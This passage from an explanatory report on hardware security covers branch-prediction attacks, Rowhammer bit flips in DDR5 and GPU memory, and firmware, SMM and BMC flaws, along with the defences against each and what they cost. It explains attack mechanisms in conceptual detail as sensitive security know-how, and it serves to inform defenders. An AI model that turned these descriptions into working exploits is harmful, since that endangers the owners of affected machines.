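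In its *TONTOU* notice (2026), Intel says it has not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors, and the researchers haven't built one. Their Intel tests used a gap they had deliberately lengthened, and a real attacker would also have to find a suitable gadget among the kernel's legitimate branch destinations. Trujillo and Yan reply that earlier work has already found such gadgets. Branch History Injection supports their argument, since it also seemed impractical until someone found what it lacked. Intel's guidance doesn't mention interrupts, so someone following it probably wouldn't know to guard against them.

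Intel chips are also harder to repair. On AMD chips, the kernel can clean the return list again after the interrupt. MIT News explains in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* that clearing the branch history again on an older Intel chip might help the attacker, because the attack needs a consistent history and clearing would provide one. Newer Intel chips have the barrier instruction, which should work according to its description. If someone builds a full attack on an older Intel chip, there may be no low-overhead fix.

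Arm later told The Hacker News that some of its processors may show aspects of the behaviour, but that an attacker would not directly control the predicted destination. It also considers its existing guidance sufficient. The guidance may be sufficient, but that claim rests on Arm's own analysis.

### Branch Target Reuse: predictions that outlive their code

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs. Browsers use one for JavaScript, and Linux uses one for the BPF filters that programs load into the kernel. These compilers often write new code into memory that recently held old code. The processor runs the new code correctly, but it may keep predictions that point to where the old code began. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), a paper from the VUSec research group in Amsterdam, shows how to exploit those stale predictions.

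The attacker loads a filter and runs it, so that the processor records its starting address. The attacker then replaces it with another filter that occupies some of the same memory. At the next jump, the processor briefly goes to the old starting address, which is now in the middle of the new code. Instructions on x86 chips vary in length, so bytes that are harmless numbers when read from the proper start can form different instructions when read from the middle. VUSec's attack uses those instructions as its gadget.

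Keeping user and kernel predictions apart does not help, because the processor formed the prediction while the kernel itself was running a legitimate filter. VUSec's exploit leaked 8 bytes per second on modern Intel processors despite all enabled mitigations. It needed to read very little because it used the kernel's own records to find the right process. On a standard Ubuntu 24.04 system, it recovered the administrator's password hash in three to five minutes, according to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026). VUSec also defeated an optional Linux setting that disguises the numbers in filters.

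The evidence is weaker outside the kernel. In Firefox, VUSec showed that stale predictions survive and estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second, but did not build a complete attack. Firefox has not fully moved websites into separate processes, so a malicious page may share memory with other tabs. In Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages, the attack could jump past the instruction that confines each read to the sandbox, but the engine's own activity erased the predictions before the researchers could use them. They don't think this obstacle is fundamental.

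The chip makers replied that processors already have the means to stop the attack and that software should use them. Linux now runs the barrier command on all cores before it reuses a filter's memory. It skips this step where retpoline, the oldest variant 2 defence, already protects the jump into the filter. In 2018, Intel had suggested that JIT compilers running untrusted code generate retpolines themselves. Oracle chose to randomise where GraalVM places its code.

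The Linux fix does not reach every machine. In July 2026, Gupta, an Intel engineer, wrote in *Backports available* that versions 5.15 and older lack the memory allocator the fix depends on and may need their own patches. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026) lists affected kernels only from version 5.18 onwards, while Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026), on a companion patch, marks all earlier versions as affected. An administrator who relies on the INCIBE record could conclude that an old kernel is safe.

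### What the mitigations cost

How much these fixes slow a processor varies widely. The first Linux patches against Retbleed slowed the researchers' test machines by 14% on AMD and 39% on Intel. Microcode for Branch Privilege Injection slowed Intel's Alder Lake by up to 2.7%. Running the full barrier on every entry to the kernel would be a simple fix for Inception on AMD's oldest Zen chips, but its overhead was between 93.1% and 239.2%. AMD chose Safe RET instead, which left the small gap that TONTOU later exploited. Blocking interrupts in that gap would also add overhead, which Trujillo and Yan did not measure.

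How much a machine slows down depends mainly on how often its programs call the kernel. A long calculation may hardly be affected, while a busy file or network server can slow down considerably. Companies that run other people's code are affected most. Wikner told Duo that these companies were probably considering newer hardware, or ways to avoid running different customers' work on one machine at the same time.

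Other operators switch mitigations off. Linux has a startup setting that disables most of them at once, which can be reasonable. If a server runs only its owner's programs, an attacker has to break in before using Spectre, and may by then have easier ways to reach the data. But the setting stays in place if the server later runs untrusted code, and it can also disable protections added after the operator chose it. For example, Linux's flush against Branch Target Reuse operates only when the variant 2 mitigations are on.

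### Is the sequence converging?

Some attacks no longer work. On newer AMD processors, the kernel does not use predictions for indirect jumps and calls, so attackers can target only returns. On a fully updated Intel machine, a program can no longer insert a destination into the kernel's predictor by the simple 2018 method or, as far as anyone has shown, by Branch Privilege Injection. Attackers now need something extra, such as a filter inside the kernel or a precisely timed interrupt.

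The leak rates don't show whether attacks are getting weaker or stronger. Horn's variant 2 attack read about 1,500 bytes per second in 2018, Inception managed 39 in 2023, and the two attacks of 2026 managed 8 and 5.47. But Training Solo reached 17,000 in 2025, and Branch Privilege Injection about 5,600. These figures come from different processors, and the researchers had more reason to show that an attack worked than to make it fast.

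The newer attacks look narrower. TONTOU's full leak works on one AMD generation, and the finished Branch Target Reuse exploits depend on Linux's filters. The fixes are also narrow, so closing one path may leave others open. *SpecIBT* (2026) notes that even the Linux kernel, after years of work by many developers, still sometimes falls to Spectre attacks. It attributes many bypasses to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between speed and security, and optimistic assumptions. More care could reduce the mistakes, but the compromises will remain as long as the complete defences slow programs so much.

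Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues (2026), a group from MIT and AMD, argue that defenders have concentrated on the wrong step of the attack, the manipulation of the processor's predictions. They say there are so many ways to influence a prediction that existing fixes are each specific to one attack and one chip design. Every attack also needs a path from the gadget to the secret, and they propose two software techniques to block that path whatever the predictor does. Neither technique depends on a particular chip, so both could in principle protect processors already in use, including from undiscovered ways of poisoning the predictor.

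## How Rowhammer flips bits in memory chips

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data, not just read it as Meltdown and Spectre do. A program that rapidly and repeatedly activates some parts of memory can flip bits in other parts that it has no permission to access. The program only makes permitted reads of its own memory, so none of the processor's checks stops it. The bits flip because of how electric charge moves between neighbouring parts of a memory chip, which no update can change.

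### Cells, rows and refresh

A computer's main memory consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chips. Each bit has its own cell, with a capacitor that stores electric charge and a transistor that connects the capacitor to the rest of the chip. The cells form a grid, and a wire called a wordline runs along each row and switches on all of that row's transistors together. To read any cell, the chip therefore has to open the whole row, typically 8 KB of data in DDR4 memory, and copy its contents into a row buffer, which is called an activation. Each chip has several banks, each with its own row buffer, and a bank must close one row before it opens another.

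The capacitors leak, so the memory controller (the circuit that sends commands to the memory) regularly has the chips refresh each row, restoring its charge before data is lost. Every row is refreshed at least once every 64 milliseconds in DDR4 and every 32 milliseconds in the newer DDR5. A cell only has to hold its charge until the next refresh, but Rowhammer makes it fail sooner. An attacker has plenty of time to do this. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, put the maximum at about 620,000 activations per DDR5 bank between one refresh of a row and the next.

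### How activations disturb a neighbouring row

The row that the attacker activates is usually called the *aggressor*, and the row next to it the *victim*. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) explains the physics by comparing tests of DDR4 chips with simulations. While the aggressor's wordline is on, tiny defects in the silicon near it trap electrons. When the wordline switches off, the defects release the electrons, and some drift into a cell in the victim row and lower its voltage. One activation moves very little charge, but thousands before the next refresh can turn a 1 into a 0.

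Only half of the victim's cells face the aggressor in this way. The aggressor's wordline just passes by the other half. While the wordline is on, its electric field pulls electrons out of these cells, and not all of the electrons return, so a 0 can become a 1. The two kinds of cell alternate along the row, and so did the two kinds of flip in the tests.

In a double-sided attack, the attacker alternately activates the rows on either side of the victim. One wordline releases electrons just as the other's field draws them towards the victim, so each aggressor needs far fewer activations. Earlier simulations predicted that double-sided attacks would suppress flips from 0 to 1, but bits in real chips flip in both directions. The 2026 simulations reproduced this only when they included the wordlines' different distances from the cell and the uneven spread of defects.

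A related effect, RowPress, comes from keeping a row open for a long time. It needs far fewer activations than Rowhammer and mostly flips different cells. Defences that only count activations could miss it, although Taneja and Qureshi note that a memory controller can handle it by limiting how long rows stay open.

### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Attackers can't choose which bits will flip. The weak cells are in different places in every memory module, so an attacker first hammers their own program's memory and records which bits change. The attacker then gets the operating system to store something valuable in one of those weak spots.

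Attackers often target the kernel's address-translation tables, called page tables. Each entry contains the number of a page, a small block of physical memory. Suppose an entry for the attacker's program contains the number 4,096, and one flipped bit changes it to 4,160. The program can now read and write page 4,160, which may belong to someone else. If that page holds another of the program's page tables, the attacker can write new entries in it and so reach any address in physical memory. The processor still checks every access correctly, but this doesn't stop the attacker because the checks rely on the altered table.

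Attackers can also corrupt a cryptographic key or a program that runs with administrator rights, such as Linux's `sudo`. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports that a recent attack could flip bits in the keys that another virtual machine on the same host uses to check remote logins. An altered key is usually much easier to break than the original.

A Rowhammer attacker must be able to run code on the machine and must know which memory addresses are in neighbouring rows. Processor makers don't always publish this information, but researchers can work it out from small differences in access times. Several groups have carried out Rowhammer attacks from inside web browsers, though nobody has publicly documented a criminal using one.

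### How many activations does it take?

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations of a row that flips a bit in a neighbouring row. Taneja and Qureshi put it at about 140,000 in 2014, when researchers first described the effect, 4,800 in 2020, and between 5,000 and 12,000 for recent DDR5.

The 2014 figure is for a single-sided attack and the later ones are for double-sided attacks, so comparing them directly overstates the drop. A double-sided threshold of 4,800 means 4,800 activations of each of the two aggressor rows, or 9,600 in total. Measured by total activations, the threshold fell about 15-fold between 2014 and 2020, rather than 29-fold, and part of that fall comes from the more effective attack method.

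Jattke (2025), in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, concludes that DDR5 cells are about as vulnerable as DDR4 cells, although many researchers expected them to be worse because they are smaller and closer together. The conclusion is based on work by Gloor, Jattke and Razavi, who built a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and can block refresh commands. This let them measure the threshold of two DDR5 devices for the first time. Two devices are a very small sample, but the result agrees with the range above. According to Taneja and Qureshi, Microsoft's engineers say the memory industry doesn't expect thresholds to fall below a few thousand.

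With 620,000 activations available before the next refresh, an attacker could still activate both of a victim row's neighbours 5,000 times each, and do this about 60 times. If DDR5 is harder to attack than DDR4, that is probably because of its built-in defences rather than sturdier cells.

### Target row refresh

The main defence in memory chips since DDR4 has been target row refresh (TRR). The chip looks for rows that are activated often and refreshes their neighbours early, using some of the time already set aside for ordinary refreshes.

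A bank has tens of thousands of rows, and counting activations for all of them would take a lot of circuitry, so TRR tracks only a few rows at a time. Some chips keep a short table of counters, while others pick rows at random. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 server memory modules from SK Hynix and found that the tracker in each bank could hold only one row.

An attacker can overwhelm a small tracker by mixing the real aggressors with a larger number of decoy rows. The tracker fills up with decoys, so the chip refreshes rows that were never in danger. *TRRespass* (2020) used this method to flip bits in DDR4 memory. Its tests also suggested that Intel's consumer systems had no Rowhammer defence switched on in the memory controller and so relied entirely on the memory makers' undocumented TRR designs.

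Later attacks also activate the aggressors more often than the decoys and time their accesses to avoid the moments when the tracker is sampling. Blacksmith (Jattke and colleagues, 2022) searches for effective patterns of this kind automatically. Before then, researchers knew how to defeat TRR on only about a third of DDR4 devices.

TRR depends partly on secrecy. An attacker who knows when a chip samples its rows can avoid those moments, and the chip's owner can't change the timing. The sampling times are hard to find because each manufacturer uses several designs. *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes open-source test boards, funded by Google, that can send precisely timed commands to DDR5 modules. The boards make it easier for defenders to check a chip, but attackers can use them too.

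DDR5 introduced refresh management, an optional feature in which the memory controller gives the chip extra time to protect its rows. Jattke tested three Intel and AMD processors and found that none used it, although the Intel processors had a different defence in the controller.

### Phoenix: breaking DDR5's defences

At first, DDR5 seemed resistant to Rowhammer. Jattke (2024) reported that an attack called ZenHammer, which worked well on DDR4, flipped bits in only one of ten DDR5 modules. The result did not show whether the other nine modules were safe or the attack was poorly suited to them.

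*Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Target Row Refresh (TRR) operates in SK Hynix's DDR5 chips. TRR has far fewer blind spots in these chips than in DDR4, and they are spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit them, an attack has to stay synchronized with the chip through thousands of refreshes, which existing methods could not do. The Phoenix attack detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing.

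A Rowhammer attack flipped bits in all 15 memory modules the researchers tested, made by SK Hynix between 2021 and 2024. On a PC with default settings, they gained full administrator ("root") access in as little as 109 seconds. The test machine used an AMD Zen 4 processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*.

The team tested only SK Hynix modules because reverse-engineering each maker's defences takes a lot of effort. They told SecurityWeek that owners should not consider other makers' DDR5 protected. That is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't show whether Samsung's or Micron's modules would fail the same way.

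Nobody can update the TRR circuits in a module already sold, and the researchers expect these modules to "remain vulnerable for many years". But the memory controller can refresh the modules more often. Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix on the test systems but slowed those systems by 8.4%.

Tripling the refresh rate probably works by giving TRR more chances to act and leaving fewer gaps for Phoenix to use. Flips probably remain physically possible, because an attacker would still have time for roughly 200,000 activations between refreshes, far more than the threshold. If this explanation is right, a different pattern of activations might get past the faster refresh, since the researchers showed only that Phoenix did not.

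### Why error correction doesn't stop Rowhammer

Servers usually have error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits that let the machine repair or detect a few flips. A common kind repairs one flipped bit in a block of data and detects two. Three or more flips can produce the same check result as a single flip, in which case the machine changes the wrong bit and treats the data as corrected.

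Microsoft once described ECC as part of Azure's protection, saying it detected and corrected the kinds of Rowhammer errors the company had produced in its tests. That conclusion was reasonable for those tests, but better attacks flip more bits, so more blocks contain several flips at once. According to Google, current ECC wasn't designed as a security measure and can't reliably detect errors caused by an attacker.

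Kamadan and colleagues showed how error-correcting code (ECC) fails on Intel servers with DDR4 memory. They flipped bits in all 30 of their SK Hynix modules on a specialised test board, and in 24 of them on a real server with ECC switched off. They also worked out the code used in two generations of Intel server processors. It can rebuild data when a whole memory chip fails, but two flips in certain positions can trigger an incorrect repair, and four can go undetected.

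These servers crash when they detect an error they can't repair, which makes an attack difficult. The researchers developed a way to find usable flips without causing a crash. Finding them took about two and a half hours with ECC and the other default settings on. The researchers then altered public keys in the server's memory so that it accepted digital signatures the keys' owner had not produced. Intel and the motherboard maker ASRock considered the issue out of scope.

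DDR5 chips also have built-in ECC that corrects errors before the processor sees them, but it did not stop the Phoenix attack. Google says encrypting memory doesn't help much either unless the system can also verify that nobody has altered the encrypted data.

### Rowhammer on graphics processors

Graphics processors (GPUs) have their own memory, often a type called GDDR. In 2025, GPUHammer was the first attack to flip bits in this memory. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU also available in the cloud, it produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte. The attack used them to corrupt machine-learning models and make them less accurate.

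Three attacks in 2026 took control of the GPU's page tables, which are stored in its own memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) first had to find where NVIDIA's driver puts these tables. The driver normally keeps them away from users' data, but once the original area is full, it places new ones among ordinary pages, where an attacker can hammer the rows next to them. With control of the tables, the researchers could read other programs' GPU memory, including secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library. They also reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models from as much as 80% to zero by changing one branch instruction in another NVIDIA library.

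GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach also took over the rest of the computer. The first two needed the IOMMU switched off. This unit limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU may read and write. GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on, by altering data that the GPU was allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver trusted. The driver runs in the kernel, and the altered data caused it to overwrite kernel memory, which gave the attacker root access.

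All of these attacks required the GPU's ECC to be off. This was realistic, since GPUBreach found two cloud companies that left it off by default. ECC can slow these GPUs by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory, but owners could block the attacks by turning it on, as NVIDIA recommended.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame that defence by producing many more flips. Earlier attacks had activated aggressors and decoys about equally, because a GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row into a single activation. Lin and Qu's team found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that TRR on these GPUs acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, which leaves long gaps between its interventions.

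| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB (ECC off) | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Less accurate machine-learning models |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 | Control of the computer, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of the computer, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | Control of the computer, with the IOMMU off |
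| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | Page tables taken over in about a minute |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | Page tables taken over in about a minute |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | Page tables taken over in under a minute |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the computer, even with ECC on |

For comparison, Blacksmith reached up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte on ordinary DDR4. With so many flips, some fall close together. With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips that ECC could have detected but not repaired, and two triple flips that it would have missed.

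Lin and colleagues could test GPUThor against ECC only on their own A6000, because their cloud provider didn't let them enable ECC on the other three GPUs. In four banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one triple bit flip that ECC miscorrected without raising an alarm. That miscorrected error was enough to gain root access with the IOMMU on.

Attackers can also use detected errors, because the GPU lets running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds after such an error before it stops them. The attack needs less than one millisecond to change the attacker's privileges in the computer's main memory, and the change remains after the GPU program ends. This version works only with the IOMMU off. In both versions, finding suitable bits took about four days and the final attack took under two minutes. The tests with ECC also assumed that the attacker was the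 GPU's only user, so they don't show that one cloud customer can take over another's work on a shared, ECC-protected GPU.

An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier job. Hammering the A6000 caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error stops every running program until someone resets the GPU. With a typical recovery time of 18 minutes, the GPU would be unavailable for nearly a quarter of the day.

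GPUThor found no flips on seven other GPU models or product families, including the newer L4 and L40, the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X memory) and the A30 (HBM2). Those GPUs may have better defences or may need a different attack. The researchers did not test GDDR7, HBM3 or HBM3e, which many of the newest GPUs use. These memory types, like DDR5, have additional ECC inside the chips. NVIDIA says in a security notice that several GPU generations, up to Blackwell, may be susceptible.

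### Refreshing neighbours at random

In a defence called PARA, the memory controller refreshes a row's neighbours with a small probability *p* each time the row opens. PARA doesn't track which rows open, so it has no small table that an attacker could fill with decoys, and the attacker can't predict the random choices.

If each activation of a row triggers a refresh with probability *p*, the chance that *n* activations trigger no refresh is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Taneja and Qureshi use *p* = 1/150 for memory with a threshold of 3,000. The chance that 3,000 activations trigger no refresh is then (149/150)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. A double-sided attack needs this to happen for both aggressor rows, so its chance is the square of that number, about 4 in a billion billion.

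The probability has to be this small because attackers can try many times a second and a server has many banks. Taneja and Qureshi chose *p* to allow one failure per bank every 10,000 years. Microsoft's Azure Cobalt 200 server processor has 768 banks of memory attached, so attacking all of them continuously would cause a failure about every 13 years on average.

PARA's weakness is that it triggers refreshes even when nobody is attacking. The controller has no record of which rows are physically adjacent, so in DDR5 it has to identify the aggressor row to the memory chip and wait while the chip refreshes the neighbours. Several banks are unavailable during each wait. A simple version with *p* = 1/150 would reduce memory bandwidth by up to 28% when a program opens rows constantly. Letting several banks share each wait cuts this loss to 3.5%.

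### Counting every row

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter, stored in extra cells along the row. When a count reaches a limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which pauses new activations while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows and resets the counter. Decoy rows don't help an attacker because the chip counts each row separately.

PRAC is an optional part of the DDR5 standard (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Loaded Dice*). Google, which helped define it, says current DDR5 systems don't support it. PRAC needs extra cells in the memory chip, so no update can add it to modules already in use.

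Taneja and Qureshi put PRAC's slowdown at about 8.4% even without an attack. The matching figure for tripling the refresh rate against Phoenix is a coincidence. PRAC slows memory because the chip must update a counter every time it closes a row. In one kind of DDR5, PRAC raises the minimum wait between closing one row and opening another from 16 to 36 nanoseconds (Kim, Baek and colleagues, *PVAC*, 2026).

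They also describe a flaw in how PRAC counts. Ordinary refreshes open every row, which increases its counter, but only an alert resets the counters. Even in an idle bank, the counters therefore climb until many reach the limit at about the same time. In a simulation with a limit of 64, this happened after about two seconds and briefly cut the available bandwidth from 92% to 21%. Current memory could use a much higher limit, which would make this rarer. Kim and colleagues propose counting the disturbances to each victim row instead, so that refreshing a row resets its own counter.

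PRAC also protects only two rows on each side of an aggressor. Qureshi (2026) points out in *SALT* that this assumes the disturbance doesn't matter beyond that distance. An alert also delays other programs, so it can reveal something about how they use memory. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the first analysis of side channels that Rowhammer defences create in this way. Despite these drawbacks, PRAC removes the weakness that defeated TRR, where an attacker could hide a row from the tracker.

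### Sigries: switching between two defences

Microsoft's Sigries is in the Cobalt 200's memory controller, so it doesn't need new memory chips. This is useful because some cloud companies reuse memory modules from retired servers, and modules without PRAC may stay in use after their original machines are gone.

Sigries combines tracking with random refresh. It divides each bank into sections, each with a small table of frequently activated rows. Normal programs rarely fill the table, so they don't slow down. If a table overflows, Sigries switches that section to PARA for several minutes and then switches back.

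An attack can succeed when the controller switches from its tables to PARA. Suppose the threshold is 3,000 activations. The controller clears its tables every 32 milliseconds, so an attacker might have activated a row up to 1,500 times just before a table was cleared. Overflowing the table takes another 1,500 activations, which leaves between zero and 1,500 for PARA to act before the row reaches the threshold. With 1,500 left, each aggressor has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping, but with 75 left, the chance is about 61%. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that both aggressors escape in 4.2% of attempts, averaged over all possible timings.

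Microsoft knew about this weak period and limited it to about one hour per year for each section. But the Cobalt 200's memory has an estimated 6,144 sections, and an attacker can go through them in turn, attacking one while the others return to normal. This way, there is a section in its weak period 70% of the time. With a 4.2% chance of success per attempt, the attacker needs on average 34 periods of 32 milliseconds, or about one second, compared with 13 years against PARA alone.

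Taneja and Qureshi also found a problem with the switch back to tracking, which Microsoft had described as always safe. A row can leave the random phase with up to 2,500 activations that triggered no refresh, and then receive another 1,500 before the tracker acts. This would take a good deal of luck, however, and the one-second estimate doesn't depend on it.

The estimate comes from a calculation, not an attack on a real Cobalt 200. Microsoft has not published Sigries' settings, so Taneja and Qureshi inferred them, including the table size, the number of sections and the probability of a random refresh. They also count a failure whenever a row passes 3,000 activations without a refresh of its neighbours, while the DDR5 thresholds they cite start at 5,000. If the weakest row needed 5,000 activations and the other settings were as they assume, PARA would always have at least 2,000 more activations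 in which to act, and by the same arithmetic the attack would take centuries. The severity of the weakness therefore depends on the safety margin Microsoft chose, which outsiders don't know.

The proposed repair, FiRM, makes the tracker and the random refresh share one limit of 3,000 activations. It raises the refresh probability to 1 in 25 just after a switch to random refresh, when a row may already be close to the limit, and lowers it once that danger has passed. It also replaces the tables with simple counters that take less than half the space. FiRM would need a new memory controller. However, Sigries was designed with adjustable settings, so Microsoft may be able to reduce the risk on existing processors by making random refreshes more frequent.

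## Firmware, boot ROMs and management engines

A computer runs several programs before its operating system starts, and each one determines what runs next. Someone who alters one of these early programs can control everything that follows, including any software meant to detect intruders. Manufacturers try to prevent this by having each program check the next one before starting it. This sequence of checks, called the chain of trust, usually begins in the boot ROM.

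### From power-on to the operating system

The checks rely on digital signatures. A maker keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for each program it releases. A device with the matching public key can confirm that a signature fits a program but can't produce new signatures. To save time, the maker signs a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The boot ROM or the fuses beside it hold the first public key, or a hash of that key.

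On a PC with an AMD processor, a small Arm core called the security processor runs before the main cores, starting from its own boot ROM. According to *Uncover, Understand, Own*, a talk at the German hacker conference 36C3, this processor loads its own firmware, then the BIOS starts, and then the operating system. The security processor's firmware and the BIOS share one flash memory chip on the motherboard.

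A modern BIOS follows a standard called UEFI. It sets up the memory and devices, then looks for a bootloader, the small program on the disk that loads the operating system. When a feature called Secure Boot is on, the BIOS starts the bootloader only if it is signed with an approved key and isn't on a list of forbidden programs. The bootloader checks the kernel in the same way, and the kernel can check its drivers.

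A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved a program, but the program may still have bugs and may read unsigned files. *BrokenTrust* (2026), a talk by the firmware security company Binarly, revisits LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in the code that displays a logo during startup. Binarly found crashes within seconds of feeding that code random input. A malformed logo on the disk could make the firmware run an attacker's code before the operating system loaded, even though every signed program was intact.

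Reinstalling the operating system rewrites the disk but doesn't change the motherboard's flash chip. Malicious code in that chip runs again at the next startup, before the new system loads, and can infect it. The owner may have to rewrite the chip with an external device, because an update that runs on the infected machine has to go through the infected firmware.

### System management mode

Part of the firmware stays active after startup. In system management mode (SMM), an x86 processor pauses the operating system and runs firmware code to handle hardware events. *The Memory Sinkhole* (Domas, 2015) calls this mode "Ring -2" because it is more privileged than the kernel (Ring 0) or a hypervisor (Ring -1). SMM code has its own area of memory, and if the kernel tries to read that area, the hardware returns a meaningless value.

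This protects SMM from a compromised kernel, but also hides malicious SMM code from security software. Attackers therefore look for mistakes in the handlers, the routines that respond to each event. *SmuFuzz* (2026), which presents a tool for testing handlers, points out that vendors commonly write them in languages that don't prevent memory errors. A GCVE entry (2026) describes another kind of mistake, disclosed in May, in firmware for several AMD processors. A handler could call code outside SMM's protected memory, where a hostile kernel might have replaced it.

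New firmware can correct such mistakes, but the processor vendor's fix reaches a machine only if the machine's maker includes it in its firmware. Quarkslab's *Being Overlord on the Steam Deck with 1 Byte* reports new SMM flaws in Valve's handheld and one that was already public but still unpatched in Valve's firmware.

### The other computers inside a computer

AMD's security processor is one of several small computers that run alongside the main processor. Intel's counterpart is the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME). Most servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators repair them or reinstall their operating systems remotely.

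| Computer | Location | When it starts | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel CSME | The chipset, or the same package as the processor | Before the main cores | Startup checks, stored keys and, on business PCs, remote management |
| AMD security processor | Inside the main processor | Before the main cores | Startup, stored keys and encryption for virtual machines |
| BMC | A separate chip on a server's motherboard | When the server is plugged in | Power, screen, keyboard, startup disk and firmware updates |

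*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) describes the baseboard management controller (BMC) as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash, operating system and user accounts. It keeps running after the server is switched off, until someone cuts the mains power. Some models can read and write part of the server's main memory without the server's operating system detecting it.

Reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing its disks does not affect the BMC. Updating the BMC's firmware should remove malicious code, but the BMC itself reports which version it runs, and one implant found in 2021 faked firmware updates.

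### Mistakes in ROM: checkm8 and CVE-2019-0090

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which are used in iPhones from the 4S (2011) to the 8 and X (2017). The ROM has a recovery mode that accepts software over USB. In this mode, the ROM can free a block of memory and later use it as though it still held the original data. An attacker who has filled the block with other data can take control before the ROM checks any signature.

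Apple could not correct the code in phones it had already sold, so the whole flaw remains in them. It is of limited use to an attacker, who needs the phone and a cable and has to repeat the attack after every restart because it changes nothing in the ROM. The attack also doesn't reveal the owner's passcode, which is needed to decrypt the owner's data, along with a key held in a separate part of the chip. Apple's chips from the A12 onwards resist the attack.

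The CSME flaw CVE-2019-0090 seemed at first to be an ordinary firmware bug, and Intel released a fix in 2019. In March 2020, Mark Ermolov and colleagues at the Russian security company Positive Technologies reported that the cause was in the boot ROM. When the CSME starts, it runs briefly before turning on the unit that keeps other devices out of its memory. During that time, a device that writes to memory directly could take over the CSME.

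Intel's update blocked one such device, a sensor controller, but the researchers expected that attackers could find other routes. They were most concerned about a hardware key that they said a whole generation of chipsets shared. Someone who extracted it from one machine could undermine the protection of stored keys on all the others. The researchers had not extracted it when they published. Intel said that an attacker would need specialised equipment and physical access.

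Both mistakes are permanent. Attacking one iPhone with checkm8 doesn't help an attacker with the next, but extracting a key from one CSME might affect machines the attacker has never touched. This difference depends more on how the designers distributed the keys than on the bugs.

### Sinkclose and the BMC flaw CVE-2024-54085

Sinkclose is a flaw in AMD processors that lets a kernel-level attacker run code in System Management Mode (SMM). Enrique Nissim and Krzysztof Okupski of the security company IOActive disclosed it in August 2024, but it dates back to about 2006. An old compatibility setting controls whether certain reads go to SMM's protected memory or to a device that uses the same addresses. AMD's lock on SMM settings didn't cover this setting. A hostile kernel can change it so that SMM runs the right instructions with the wrong data, which can steer it into code the attacker has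 prepared.

AMD could repair most recent processors with new firmware or microcode, but it left out its oldest Ryzen desktop chips. On a typical PC, the fix depended on a BIOS update from the motherboard's maker, so a processor that AMD considers fixed may still be vulnerable in a machine that hasn't received the update.

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) sells to many server makers. It lets an attacker log in to the BMC over the network without a password or any account on the server, which makes it much easier to exploit than Sinkclose. Maruccia, in *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*, reports a severity of 10 out of 10 and warns that a server's maker may not have released a patch. The security company Eclypsium found the flaw, and attackers were using it by June 2025, three months after its disclosure,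 according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025).

Other makers' BMCs have similar problems. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team found 18 flaws in BMC firmware and turned them into nine working exploits. In August 2026, HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed flaws in products from 31 vendors. Most require a valid login, but he found four ways in without one.

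runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists HPE, Dell, Supermicro and AMI among the affected makers and advises owners to keep BMCs off the internet while the vendors prepare patches. Before this research, an attacker could take over, without logging in, 2.0% of the 125,430 management devices that Moore measured on the internet. The new flaws raised the share to 22.9%. The device total includes suspected decoys, which made up about a fifth of the machines that answered. Excluding them would raise the share to roughly 29%, close to the 29.2% he measured on companies' internal networks.

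IPMI 2.0, the usual protocol for managing servers remotely, requires a BMC to send a value derived from a user's password before that user has logged in. An attacker can then test guesses against the value offline, as fast as their own computers allow. A firmware update cannot remove this weakness from a device that follows the standard. Dan Farmer described the problem in 2013. In July 2026, The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* reported that two thirds of the 36,872 exposed IPMI interfaces in a new survey still sent the value before login. A long random password makes guessing impractical, and owners who don't need IPMI can often turn it off.

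### PKfail and the difficulty of revoking

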